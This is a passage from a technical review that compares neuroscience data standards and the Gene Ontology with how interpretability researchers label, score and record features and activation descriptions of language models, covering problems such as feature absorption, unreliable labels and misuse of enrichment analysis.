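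The DANDI archive has cost more than the pilot's three full-time posts. Iyer, Maxson Jones and colleagues, in *The BRAIN Initiative data-sharing ecosystem*, report that it had received $8.3 million from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) by June 2024, when it held 640 public data sets of all kinds, or about $13,000 per data set. Amazon stores the public files under a programme for open data, and NWB's software has had separate grants.

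De Vries and colleagues write that producing valid files from a laboratory's own data often takes a dedicated programmer. NWB's staff have written conversion software for some laboratories, and others write their own. *Retrosplenial cortex enables context-dependent goal-directed sensorimotor transformation*, for example, used its own conversion software for its recordings from mice.

NeuroConv is a free Python library that automates part of the work of converting recordings to NWB. Mayorquin, Baker and colleagues (2025) developed it with more than 50 laboratories. Converting a supported format takes about five lines of code. The library reads the source file, copies any metadata it finds, lets the user correct or add to it, and writes the NWB file. It processes large recordings in pieces and has converted files of more than 100 GB on computers with 8 GB of memory.

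| Task | What NeuroConv automates | What the laboratory still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Reading files | 47 known formats | Write a reader for its own formats |
| Metadata | Copies what the source files contain | Supply missing details about the animal, the conditions or the calibration |
| Timing | Aligns recordings that share a pulse signal | Make sure the devices receive such a signal |
| Behaviour | Reads the output of common tracking programs | Describe the task and its rules |

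Custom formats cause the most trouble because they vary between laboratories and within one laboratory over time. Someone also has to update each custom reader when the format or NeuroConv changes. People who don't write code can use NWB GUIDE, which has a graphical interface, but Mayorquin and colleagues consider it too rigid for complex experiments.

They are also developing an agent, based on a language model, that writes conversion code and checks the result with NWB Inspector. Such an agent could remove much of the programming, but it could not recover a drug dose or electrode position that nobody recorded during the experiment. A converter for old activation files would have the same problem if nobody had recorded the model revision.

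### Too restrictive and not restrictive enough

De Vries and colleagues report that critics call NWB "too restrictive" because converting data to it takes work, and "not restrictive enough" because it does not enforce enough conventions for metadata, especially for behavioural tasks. Both complaints can be true, because the first concerns the structure of the data, where NWB is strict, and the second concerns metadata. To convert its data, a laboratory has to sort them into the right types, link each voltage channel to an electrode and put everything on one clock, which takes skill even if its own files are well organised.

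NWB is much less strict about what the data mean. In the trials table, the only required columns are the start and end of each trial, and the laboratory chooses the rest. Suppose two laboratories train mice to lick left or right. One has a column "outcome" with the values "correct" and "error". The other has a column "rewarded" with the values 1 and 0, and sometimes withholds the reward after a correct answer. Both files pass the validator. A program that compares how mice behave after an error would need separate code for each file, and its author would have to read both papers to learn that "rewarded" and "correct" mean different things. Omitting a column can be worse. If Rodgers had not marked the alternating trials, another researcher might have mistaken a trained pattern for the mice's own preference.

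Stricter rules would help people who reuse data but make more work for people who deposit it. Behaviour is also difficult to standardise because scientists keep inventing tasks, and a fixed list of fields that suits a left-or-right licking task may not suit exploring a maze. Progress has been slow. In 2022, Rübel and colleagues mentioned a working group on task descriptions, and in 2024 a team that included NWB developers proposed an extension for behavioural tasks. A year later, Mayorquin and colleagues still called standardisation in this area "elusive", and a proposal for recording experimental events was awaiting a decision.

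De Vries and colleagues consider the advantages of NWB "overwhelming" despite these faults. They expect that better tools will eventually make the standard less work than a laboratory's own conventions. They are not neutral, because the Allen Institute has invested heavily in NWB, but recording directly into NWB would remove much of the first complaint. It would do little about the second, because recording equipment does not capture the rules of the task.

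Formats for model internals can have the same two faults. For example, two records of the Dallas experiment could both be valid even if one used Oakland as the comparison and the other had none.

### Breaking changes and rival formats

The redesign left NWB files in two different layouts, and *NWB Query Engines*, which presents tools for searching NWB data, has to explain both. Some users of the Allen Brain Observatory had a similar problem when the Allen Institute updated its first recordings from Neuropixels probes, which can record hundreds of neurons at once, to the latest NWB standard. Older versions of the Institute's own software could no longer read the recordings. Each NWB file contains the version of the schema it follows, so a program can report why it cannot open a file, but someone still has to update the program or convert the data.

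NIX, one of the systems at the 2014 meeting, also stores its data in HDF5. It has a general model for arrays and their descriptions, with no special types for neurophysiology. Teeters and colleagues thought it could hold nearly everything NWB needed, but they decided against it because they would have had to add a software layer to translate between the two models, and the resulting files would have been harder to understand in a viewer. Rübel and colleagues add that NIX leaves users to design their own schemas, so files from different laboratories vary in structure and naming. This freedom can help laboratories with unusual data, because they can describe a new kind of measurement without first writing an extension.

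The International Brain Laboratory, a group of laboratories that record from mice performing one shared task, has its own file conventions. It stores each array in a separate file with a standard name, such as "spikes.times.npy" for spike times. Users can download one array without the rest and open it with almost any Python program. Because its members all run the same experiment, the group probably also has less need for a format that covers many kinds of recording. It has still published its brain-wide recordings on DANDI in NWB. AI laboratories could similarly keep their internal formats and convert only the findings they share.

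Other developers have written software that reads many formats, much as SAELens does for dictionaries. SpikeInterface, for example, lets researchers use the same commands on recordings from many devices. Rübel and colleagues see such libraries as a complement to NWB, and NeuroConv uses SpikeInterface to read many of its source files.

### The Brain Imaging Data Structure

The Brain Imaging Data Structure (BIDS), a standard for human brain scans, prescribes a folder layout and file-naming rules rather than a single container. Scans stay in their usual image format, and small text files beside them record details such as scanner timing. A laboratory can therefore adopt BIDS largely by renaming and sorting files it already has. This is probably easier than converting a recording to NWB, though BIDS also has required fields.

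OpenNeuro, the main public archive for BIDS data, checks every data set for compliance and accepts only those that pass. Its predecessor had 24 data sets in 2014, and OpenNeuro had 805 by February 2023, according to Martone. Iyer and colleagues counted 1,076 in June 2024, by which time the archive had received $7.3 million from the NIH. Mandatory checks did not stop the archive from growing, but they cannot explain all of its growth, because funders and journals began to demand data sharing in the same years. Since 2019, the NIH's BRAIN Initiative has required its grant holders to submit their data every six months to one of its archives. These include DANDI and OpenNeuro, so many neuroscientists must now produce valid files as a condition of their funding.

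## Describing what a feature does

A file can be valid even if its contents are unclear to readers. In NWB, two laboratories can describe the same licking task in columns that no program can compare. Feature labels have a similar problem. A language model wrote the label for feature 8460, "references to the state of Texas and its related institutions", after reading a sample of passages, so another group has to trust the label or repeat the work.

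### Writing and scoring a label

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe a typical procedure:

1. They run the model and its dictionary on 10 million tokens of text and save the features' activations.
2. For each feature, they show a language model 40 passages of 32 tokens in which the feature is active. They mark the active tokens and give their strengths. The language model then writes a short description of what the passages have in common.
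3. They give the description to a language model along with other passages, and test how well it predicts where the feature is active.

Writing labels for a million features this way would cost an estimated $200. Scoring the labels costs more. In the oldest method, simulation, a language model uses the label to predict the feature's strength on every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. In detection, the model only has to pick out the passages that activate the feature. In fuzzing, the model sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks are in the right places. For feature 8460, a detection test might include a passage about Houston's city council and one about French cooking, while a fuzzing test might mark "Houston" in one copy of a passage and "council" in another.

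To compare the methods with human judgement, Paulo and colleagues had people rate 81 labels against 700 passages.

| Scoring method | Cost per 100,000 features | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.69 |
| Simulation | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |
| Detection | $588 | 0.59 |
| Embedding (text similarity between label and passage) | $50 | 0.32 |

All four methods test whether a label predicts where a feature is active. The OpenAI researchers who introduced simulation warned that a predictive test cannot distinguish what a feature does from something that merely correlates with it, and Šekrst and Geld (2026) repeat this warning in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. If every test passage about Texas came from a court ruling, the labels "Texas" and "Texas law" would score about the same.

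Some features are easier to explain by their effect on the output than by the inputs that activate them. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation, although the passages that activate it have no simple pattern. For such features they propose intervention scoring, which strengthens the feature while the model writes and measures how much the resulting text helps another model guess the label. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this test. A record should therefore state whether a label describes a feature's inputs or its effects.

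### What Neuronpedia stores

Neuronpedia gives feature 19842, from a dictionary for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the label "references to Gene Ontology (GO) terms". The page names the labelling method, "oai_token-act-pair", and the language model used, GPT-4o mini. It also lists the ten output tokens that the feature promotes most and the ten it suppresses most. " Ontology" comes first, with a value of 0.72, and " GO" has 0.61, but so does "WEBPACK", the name of a programming tool. The feature is active on 0.001% of a sample of 3.1 million tokens, or about 30 tokens. The page has no score for the label.

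Researchers who upload their own features to Neuronpedia have to follow a schema that covers less than the feature pages do.

| Information | Feature page | Schema for uploaded features |
|---|---|---|
| Feature number | Yes | Required |
| Example passages with strengths | Yes | Required, in groups by strength (quantiles) |
| Promoted and suppressed tokens | Yes, with values | Optional, without values |
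| Share of tokens on which the feature is active | Yes | No field |
| Label | Yes | No field |
| Labelling method and model | Yes | No field |

The schema allows extra fields, so a researcher could add a label, but the validator would not check it. In attribution graph files, every node must have a label, in a field named "clerp", but there is no field for who wrote the label or how. The file can record who generated the graph, but that person may not have written the labels.

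Neuronpedia now lists about 40 models, and its search covers roughly 50 million features. At the prices Paulo and colleagues give, labelling 50 million features would cost about $10,000, and scoring the labels by detection about $294,000.

### Too narrow or too broad

One person can label a feature "Texas" and another can label the same feature "the Lone Star State", so a search that matches words can miss one of them. Neuronpedia reduces this problem by ranking labels by similarity of meaning instead. That helps someone find a feature, but not count the features that match, because a ranked list has no clear cutoff between matches and non-matches.

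Differences in breadth are harder to handle. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes two features in a Gemma Scope dictionary that respond to tokens starting with L, one to the lowercase letter and the other to the capital. Someone could reasonably label both "starts with L". Another group that looked up the label and suppressed only one of the features would wrongly conclude that the concept has little effect.

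The choice of example passages also affects how broad a label is. Paulo and colleagues tested labels for more than 500 features, using 100 passages that activated each feature, drawn equally from ten bands of activation strength, and 100 that did not. Labels based only on the strongest activations were concise and good at ruling out unrelated passages, but they often failed to cover weaker activations. Labels based on the full range covered more but were sometimes too vague to be useful. If the test passages had also come from the top of the range, the narrow labels would have looked better than they were. A score is therefore hard to interpret unless the record specifies how the researchers chose the passages for writing the label and for testing it.

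### Feature absorption

Even a label that fits every example can be wrong about passages where the feature is silent. Chanin and colleagues trained probes to recognise the first letter of a token in Gemma-2-2B, then looked for features that did the same job. In one layer 3 dictionary, feature 6510 seemed to mean "starts with S". Its F1 score was 0.81, where

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

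Precision is the share of the feature's activating tokens that start with S. Recall is the share of tokens starting with S that activate the feature. A feature that activated only on tokens starting with S but missed about a third of them would get the same score.

Feature 6510 does not activate on the token " short", but feature 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", does. Feature 1085's direction points towards "starts with S" only about a fifth as much as feature 6510's, but its activation on this token is about five times as strong, so it contributes a similar amount. When Chanin and colleagues suppressed feature 1085, the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" fell far more than when they suppressed any other feature. The effect disappeared when they repeated the test with the "starts with S" part removed from the feature's direction. They call this feature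 absorption, because the specific feature has taken over part of the general one.

Absorption results from the way sparse autoencoders are trained. A dictionary can represent "short" in two ways:

- [starts with S] + [short], with two active features
- [starts with S and short], with one active feature

Both reconstruct the activation equally well, but training rewards using fewer active features. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four invented features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only together with another, it merged the two in the same way as with "short".

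Absorption appeared in every dictionary tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. The reported figures are probably too low, because they include only cases where one absorbing feature had a much larger effect than the rest and the general feature did not activate at all.

An auditor who treats an inactive feature as proof that a concept is absent could be badly misled. In the public Dallas graph, several Texas features are active at "Dallas". In a larger dictionary, a Dallas feature could absorb Texas, leaving the Texas features inactive, and the graph would seem to show that the model skipped the Texas step. Recording precision and recall separately would let readers see this risk, although measuring recall requires a reliable list of cases where the feature should be active.

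### Plausible labels for untrained models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether a good score shows that a model has learned something. They trained dictionaries on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in five versions:

- the normal trained model
- the model as it was before training
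- a model with random weights throughout
- a model with random weights except for the arrays that convert tokens to and from activations
- a control in which every token received new random numbers each time it appeared

Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 features from each dictionary and scored the labels by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between the two versions was wider in the smallest models.

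One feature in a fully random model had the label "Nouns representing individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something", but its strongest examples were "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The feature responds to the token "Stark". Even a random network usually gives the same token a similar activation each time, so a dictionary can pick it out and a language model can write a description of it.

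Heap and colleagues could still tell the models apart by measuring how widely a feature's activity spreads over different tokens:

H = −Σ p(t) log p(t)

H is the entropy of p(t), the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t. A feature that responds only to "Stark" has an H of 0. With base-2 logarithms, one whose activation is split equally among eight tokens has an H of 3. H rose in later layers of trained models but stayed low in random models. Some features of the trained models responded to many different tokens and still had accurate labels, which Heap and colleagues did not see in random models.

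Their result concerns average scores, and they do not conclude that dictionaries for trained models are meaningless. A feature for a single token can be real and useful. But a label's score means little without the score that the same procedure gives for a random model, so a record should include both.

### A controlled vocabulary of concepts

A controlled vocabulary would provide terms with fixed numbers and definitions, to be used instead of the free text or alongside it. The vocabulary could also link terms, so that Texas "is a" US state and a US state "is a" place. A search for US states would then return every feature with the Texas term, even if no label contained the word "state". Researchers could count the features for places in each layer, or check which of two models has separate features for individual states.

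Researchers have tried this on vision networks. Massidda and Bacciu, in *Knowledge-Driven Interpretation of Convolutional Neural Networks*, build on Network Dissection, a method that uses images in which people have marked each object pixel by pixel. It compares the pixels where a neuron is active with those that show a given object:

overlap = pixels in both / pixels in either

Massidda and Bacciu linked the 672 object labels in these images to WordNet, a database of English word meanings connected by "is a" links. WordNet classes cats and dogs as animals, so the researchers could combine the pixels for both into an "animal" concept that nobody had labeled. This raised the number of concepts to 1,177. In one network, AlexNet, more than half of the concepts that matched a neuron came from these links.

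Even with fixed terms, the number of matches depended heavily on the choice of threshold and measure. Suppose a neuron is active on 200 pixels, made up of all 100 cat pixels in the images and 100 car pixels. Its overlap with "cat" is 100/200, or 0.5. Massidda and Bacciu prefer to divide by the number of cat pixels alone, which gives 1. With a threshold of 0.6, the neuron gets the term "cat" only under their measure.

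The marked images show where each object is, independently of any network. An equivalent for language models would need text with every token marked for thousands of concepts, including abstract ones. A language model could do the marking, but its mistakes would then affect every feature that researchers matched to the text.

More recent work tries to arrange the features themselves in a hierarchy. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, note that the field has no agreed requirements for this, and propose seven. One is that a specific feature should be active only when its more general parent is too. They measure it as

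P(parent active | child active)

In a hierarchy of features, a parent feature should be active whenever its child is, so a feature for tennis should be active whenever one for tennis rackets is. In one study, dictionaries for image models provided a reasonable basis for such hierarchies, but absorption regularly damaged them. Sometimes the parent was inactive when the child was active, and sometimes it only got weaker as the child got stronger.

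Links between terms in a vocabulary hold between concepts, but not necessarily between the features those terms describe. A program can safely list a feature with the term "Texas" under US states, but it cannot infer that a "US state" feature is active on the same token. Terms should name concepts rather than individual features, since Paulo and Belrose found that most features in large dictionaries change with the random seed.

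### Concepts without a word

Models may use concepts that people have no word for, and a fixed list of terms would omit these or put them under the nearest term. Feature 6510 is a mild example. It is easy to describe in a sentence as "starts with S, except in 'short' and some other words", but no sensible vocabulary would have a term for that, so a curator would probably choose "starts with S" and leave out the exception.

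Other cases are less clear. Heap and colleagues show a feature from the trained Pythia 6.9B that is active on "in JDK", on an unreadable symbol and on part of a Python function name. Its label begins "Various types of punctuation and grammatical elements". The feature might represent something about technical text that has no name, it might be a mixture of unrelated patterns, or the label might be bad. Free text makes this uncertainty harder to see, because the language model that writes the labels produces a fluent description in every case. A vocabulary could include a term for "no known concept", so that researchers could count such features and return to them later.

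### Descriptions in free prose

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, do without both dictionaries and fixed terms. A natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first turns an activation into a few short paragraphs of text. The second turns the text back into an activation, and training reduces the squared difference from the original:

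error = |h − h′|²

The text describes everything the method finds in one activation, such as the one at "Dallas", rather than what one feature does across many passages. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues object that older methods can express an interpretation only as a weighted sum of items from "a fixed vocabulary" of tokens or features. Prose can combine ideas freely. Neuronpedia has offered these descriptions since May 2026 (Lin and Chanin, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders*).

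The descriptions can capture information the model uses. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", the description mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then changed its rhyme to match about half the time.

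Individual statements are much less reliable. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* gives Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, where 64% of statements about the theme of a text were plausible, but only 28% of those about names and 24% of those about details. The post also describes an experiment on the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, in which one autoencoder began training with ordinary descriptions and another with deliberately false ones. By the end, the first recovered 70% of the variation in the activations and the second 68%, although 99.3% of the second one's statements were implausible. One likely reason is that even the false descriptions usually quoted the last token correctly, and this token matters most for the reconstruction.

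Šekrst and Geld argue that successfully reconstructing an activation from a text shows only that the text identifies the activation, not that it explains what the activation does. A description that mentioned cowboys every time "Dallas" appeared could pass the test without mentioning Texas. They consider interventions such as the Dallas swap a better standard because the check does not depend on the explanation.

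Newer versions of the autoencoder produce fewer unsupported claims. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, trains the first copy to write text that fits the whole range of activations it could describe, which slows the growth of unsupported details. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduce false claims partly by reading several layers and positions, but find that long training can make the descriptions less useful for some auditing tasks. A stored description should therefore identify the exact version of the autoencoder that produced it.

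Results from free-prose descriptions weaken the case for describing findings only in fixed terms. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing a description or translating it into French barely affected the reconstruction made from it, but cutting it to two or three sentences made the reconstruction much worse. Reducing the description to a few fixed terms would probably lose even more information.

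Researchers need categories to count descriptions. To study why Claude sometimes answered English prompts in other languages, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues searched the descriptions for the names of languages. To measure how often Claude suspected it was being tested, they had a language model label each description "aware" or "not aware". Its labels matched those of two authors in 97% of 186 cases. Both times they created their own categories. Another lab can reproduce the counts only if the record contains the original descriptions, the definition of each category and the instructions given to the model that labelled the descriptions.

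## The Gene Ontology: a shared vocabulary with evidence attached

Categories that researchers invent for one study rarely suit another laboratory. Biologists built the Gene Ontology (GO), a controlled vocabulary for what genes do, to give many databases categories they could share for decades. Every statement that uses GO includes a reference and a code for the kind of evidence supporting it.

### Three databases, three vocabularies

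In the late 1990s, separate databases held findings about the genes of the fruit fly, the mouse and baker's yeast. Many genes have counterparts in all three, so an experiment on yeast can help explain a mouse gene. But the same process might be called "translation" in one database and "protein synthesis" in another, which made it nearly impossible to compare species.

*The Saccharomyces Genome Database*, a history of the yeast database, traces GO to conversations between Michael Ashburner of the fly database (FlyBase), Judith Blake of the mouse database and Mike Cherry of the yeast database. They agreed to build something "that none could own exclusively". Ashburner and colleagues presented it in 2000 in *Gene Ontology: tool for the unification of biology*.

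Paul Allen rejected a consortium for the brain atlas a few years later, but the GO consortium has lasted more than 25 years, probably in part because it divides the work. According to *The Gene Ontology Resource*, the member databases describe their own genes, while a small team of ontology developers maintains the vocabulary.

### Terms and the links between them

GO describes gene products, the proteins and RNA molecules that cells make from genes. It has three branches. *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* (Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues, 2025) gives the number of terms in each as of July 2025.

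| Branch | What a term describes | Example | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular function | What a single gene product or complex does | DNA-binding transcription factor activity | 10,155 |
| Biological process | A programme of activities with one objective | DNA-templated DNA replication | 25,699 |
| Cellular component | A place in the cell, or a stable complex of molecules | mitochondrion | 4,052 |

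Each term has an identifier, a name and a definition. For example, GO:0000016 is named "lactase activity" and is defined as the reaction that splits lactose into glucose and galactose. The entry also lists synonyms, each marked as exact or broader, so people can search with the words they already use.

Links between terms have types, such as "is a", "part of" and "regulates". For example, an "is a" link connects lactase activity to hydrolase activity. The terms and links form a directed acyclic graph, in which a term can have several parents but no chain of links leads back to its starting point.

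An annotation links a gene product to a term. According to the Gene Ontology Consortium's *Introduction to GO annotations*, an annotation to one term also applies to every more general term that "is a" and "part of" links lead to. For example, one paper placed the small human protein SMIM26 in the mitochondrion, and another placed it in the mitochondrial outer membrane. If curators record both locations, the annotations differ in detail but don't conflict, and a search for proteins in the mitochondrion returns both because the membrane is part of the mitochondrion.

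"Regulates" links do not pass annotations up in this way. A protein that regulates DNA replication may take no part in the copying itself.

### One annotation, field by field

The Gene Ontology Consortium's *GO Annotation File (GAF) 2.2* defines 17 fields for each annotation, 12 of them required. The table shows the required fields of a real annotation from a copy of the GO data on Hugging Face.

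| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Database | UniProtKB | The protein database that issued the next identifier |
| Object identifier | A0A087X1C5 | The gene product |
| Symbol | CYP2D7 | Its readable name |
| Relation | NOT enables | It does not perform the function |
| GO identifier | GO:0070330 | The term "aromatase activity" |
| Reference | PMID:18838503 | The paper, by its number in the PubMed index |
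| Evidence code | IDA | Inferred from direct assay |
| Aspect | F | Molecular function |
| Object type | protein | What kind of gene product it is |
| Taxon | 9606 | Human |
| Date | 20150123 | 23 January 2015 |
| Assigned by | UniProt | The group that made the annotation |

The relation distinguishes claims that share a term. A protein that "enables" a function performs it, while one that "contributes to" a function belongs to a complex that performs it as a whole. "Located in" means that researchers detected the protein in a place, and "is active in" means that it does its work there. The format has required a relation since version 2.2, released in 2021. If a contributing group leaves it out, the consortium's software adds the most general relation for that branch.

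The last field names a database, so the file does not identify the curator who read the paper. Optional fields can add the cell type, the target of a reaction or the exact variant of a protein.

NOT reverses the meaning of the whole line, so a program that skips it will list CYP2D7 among the proteins with aromatase activity. It also reverses the direction in which an annotation spreads, so NOT annotations pass down to more specific terms. If a protein does not have protein kinase activity, it cannot have any specific kind of protein kinase activity. NOT annotations do not pass up to more general terms, because the protein might still be another type of enzyme. Curators use NOT only when readers might expect the function and there is positive evidence against it, which an inconclusive experiment does not provide.

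The same data set contains an annotation that CYP2D7 does enable aromatase activity, with the same evidence code, date and curating group but a different paper. In that paper, a variant of the protein from human brains turned codeine into morphine in cultured Neuro2a cells. In the paper cited for the opposing annotation, researchers made the protein in insect cells and found no morphine. The consortium keeps both annotations while such a conflict is unresolved, so users can see the disagreement and look up the experiments. Neither paper's abstract mentions aromatase, so users may also question the choice of term.

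### Evidence codes

The Gene Ontology Consortium's *Guide to GO evidence codes* groups the codes into six families.

| Family | Example | Basis of the annotation |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental | IMP, inferred from mutant phenotype | An experiment on the gene or its product |
| Phylogenetic | IBA, inferred from biological aspect of ancestor | A reviewed model of how related genes gained and lost functions |
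| Computational | ISS, inferred from sequence or structural similarity | An analysis of sequences or other data, with varying input from a curator |
| Author statement | TAS, traceable author statement | A statement in the cited paper |
| Curator statement | IC, inferred by curator | A curator's judgement from other annotations |
| Electronic | IEA, inferred from electronic annotation | An automatic method, with no review of the individual result |

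Some codes need further information. An IC annotation must name the GO terms from which the curator drew the inference, and an ISS annotation can name the similar gene product. When the field lists several items, a vertical bar between them means that each supports the annotation independently, and a comma means that they support it only together. For example, a curator puts a bar between two mutations that each disrupt a process, but commas between three mutations that a worm must have together to show the effect.

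The Gene Ontology Consortium's *Guide to GO Evidence Codes* warns that the codes "cannot be used as a measure of the quality of the annotation", because methods within one family vary in reliability and researchers can apply a good method badly. For example, the two CYP2D7 annotations have the same code, but at least one is probably wrong.

Experimental annotations are a minority, but their share depends on how many automatic ones a release includes. Aleksander and colleagues count 1,135,364 experimental annotations in July 2025, excluding those that record only that a protein binds another protein. That is about 13% of the total in the March 2026 release, but 8% in the June release. They also report that, of about 108,000 annotations for RNA molecules that do not code for proteins, 12% rest on direct experiments, 5% on other evidence that a curator has reviewed, and 83% on computation alone.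 In an earlier and much larger collection, described in *A guide to best practices for Gene Ontology (GO) manual annotation*, curators had made only 1.1 million of 126 million annotations.

### Linking annotations into causal models

Standard annotations are independent of each other. They can show that three enzymes take part in making the amino acid serine, but not the order in which the enzymes act. GO Causal Activity Models, or GO-CAMs, add this information.

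The basic unit of a GO-CAM is an activity, which consists of a molecular function and the gene product that performs it. A curator adds where in the cell the activity occurs, the larger process it belongs to and, where relevant, its input and output molecules. Causal relations connect the activities, for example to record that one has a positive or negative effect on the next. Each element has its own evidence, and several pieces of evidence can support the same statement.

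In July 2025 there were 1,571 of these models, nearly five times as many as three years earlier. The 907 human models cover 1,606 gene products, so most human genes are not yet in any of them. Curators complete standard training and then build the models by hand in a visual editor.

Joining models can expose gaps in what biologists know. PomBase, the database for fission yeast, combined its models into one large network. The network included steps for which nobody has identified the protein responsible. Some pathways that seem essential also had genes in the middle that the yeast can live without, which suggests that another route exists or that the pathway was modeled incorrectly.

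GO-CAMs also help keep the vocabulary small. GO used to have terms such as "histone H4 acetylation involved in response to DNA damage stimulus", which combined an activity and its context in one name. A GO-CAM can express this by linking two simpler terms, so the editors removed the long one.

### What biologists use GO for

*The Gene Ontology resource* reports that more than 100,000 publications had cited GO by 2020. Biologists use it to look up single genes, narrow down which gene causes a patient's disease, and interpret experiments that measure thousands of genes at once. Its terms for how microbes disrupt their hosts can help companies that make DNA screen orders for dangerous sequences. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a philanthropic organisation, used GO to reward correct answers while training a language model on biology.

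GO's size is harder to state. The Gene Ontology Consortium published counts in *March 2026 GO Release (2026-03-25) Now Available* (2026) and *Important* (2026).

| Count | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Terms | 38,560 | 38,263 |
| Annotations | 8,883,119 | 14,736,040 |
| Gene products | 1,703,116 | 1,750,636 |
| Species | 5,557 | 171 |

The number of annotations rose by 66% in three months, while the number of gene products rose by 3% and the number of species fell by 97%. Curators can't have learned that much, or lost that many species, in one spring. The consortium reorganised its files for the June release, and a change in which species and automatic annotations it includes is the likeliest explanation. The count of experimental annotations is a better measure of growth. It rose by 14% between November 2022 and July 2025. (Aleksander and colleagues give 12%, apparently because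 they divided the increase by the later total.)

### Enrichment analysis

The most common use of GO is enrichment analysis. An experiment often produces a list of genes, such as those that a drug makes more active. The analysis tests whether genes with a particular GO term appear in the list more often than expected by chance.

Suppose 20 genes are active in an animal's liver, 5 of which have the term "lipid metabolic process", meaning that they help to process fats. A drug changes the activity of 4 of the 20, including 3 of the fat genes. If the drug acted on genes at random, the expected number of fat genes among the 4 would be 4 × 5/20, or 1. The probability of getting at least k is

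P = Σ C(K, i) × C(N − K, n − i) / C(N, n), summed over every possible i from k upwards

Here N is the number of genes that could have been in the list (20), K is the number of those with the term (5), n is the length of the list (4), and k is the number of listed genes with the term (3). C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. There are 4,845 ways to choose 4 genes from 20. Of these, 10 × 15 = 150 include exactly three genes with the term, and 5 include four. P is therefore 155/4,845, or about 0.03.

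The N genes are called the background, and choosing the wrong one is a common mistake. Suppose the animal has 40 genes, and the other 20 are inactive in the liver and unrelated to fats. A researcher who uses all 40 as the background gets 355/91,390, or about 0.004. The drug's effect is the same, and the result looks eight times less likely to be chance only because liver genes are more likely than others to process fats.

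Wijesooriya and colleagues examined 186 open-access articles in *Urgent need for consistent standards in functional enrichment analysis* (2022). In 95% of the analyses that used this kind of test, the researchers had chosen an inappropriate background or had not described it. In 43% of analyses, they had not corrected for the number of tests. Correction matters because software usually tests thousands of terms. Even if the drug did nothing, about 50 of 1,000 terms would pass a threshold of 0.05 by chance. The survey combines wrong backgrounds with undescribed ones, so it doesn't establish how many of the published conclusions were false, and readers of those articles could not tell either.

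Another problem is that analysis software can contain old copies of the annotations. *Impact of outdated gene annotations on pathway enrichment analysis* (Wadi et al., 2016) surveyed about 3,900 papers from 2015 and found that 67% cited outdated software. That software detected only 26% of the processes and pathways that current data would have revealed.

The consortium archives every release under a date and a permanent identifier, and asks authors to cite the release they used so that others can repeat the analysis. It can't make the owners of separate tools update their data, or make authors follow the advice. Release dates are also easy to get wrong. Aleksander and colleagues ask readers to cite the release, but they date their own comparison release November 2025, while the link beside it leads to the November 2022 release.

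Users complain most often about long lists of similar terms. The rule that passes annotations up the graph lengthens these lists, because a group of genes that stands out for a specific term may also stand out for several of its parents. For human genes, the consortium now offers the functionome, a smaller, reviewed set of annotations. Aleksander and colleagues report that analyses with this set return far fewer terms and still find the relevant ones.

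### A vocabulary that keeps changing

For many years, when curators couldn't find a GO term for an experiment, they asked for a new one and the editors added it. This produced duplicates and terms too vague to use consistently. The editors have since worked from the top down, and between November 2022 and July 2025 they added 768 terms and removed 4,173.

Many of the removed terms did not clearly distinguish a function from a process. For instance, "DNA methylation on cytosine" was a process term that duplicated an existing molecular function term. Other terms described what happens when researchers disturb a gene, or chemical reactions that do not occur in living things.

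When the editors remove a term, curators have to review the annotations that used it. Replacing "methylated histone binding" and related terms with more precise ones required curators to review more than 2,000 annotations by hand. The editors mark old identifiers as obsolete rather than deleting them and, where possible, add a "replaced by" link, so a program that encounters an old identifier can find its successor. Since 2022 they have also stopped merging terms. A vocabulary for features would need similar rules from the start, since its first terms would probably be no better than GO's.

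### Disagreement between curators

Two trained curators can read the same paper and choose different terms. In *An evaluation of GO annotation retrieval for BioCreAtIvE and GOA* (2005), Camon and colleagues found that curators at the European Bioinformatics Institute chose exactly the same term only 39% of the time, even though 91% to 100% of their annotations were correct. This can happen because a paper may support several terms, and a curator can choose a broader or narrower one. The annotations are therefore more reliable than the low agreement suggests, but a missing annotation may only mean that a different curator read the paper.

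The consortium has tried several remedies. *The Gene Ontology's Reference Genome Project* (2009) describes a joint effort to annotate related genes in different organisms within one framework, partly to make the databases more consistent. For RNA molecules that regulate genes, where the terms are hard to apply, the consortium has published worked examples and decision trees. Aleksander and colleagues write that GO-CAMs have also made annotations more consistent, because curators must specify how each activity relates to the next. This is plausible, but the paper gives no new measure of agreement to compare with the 2005 figure.

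### Copied errors

Biologists cannot test every gene in every species, so they copy annotations of function from genes with similar sequences. A copied annotation is wrong if the original is wrong or if the two genes do different things.

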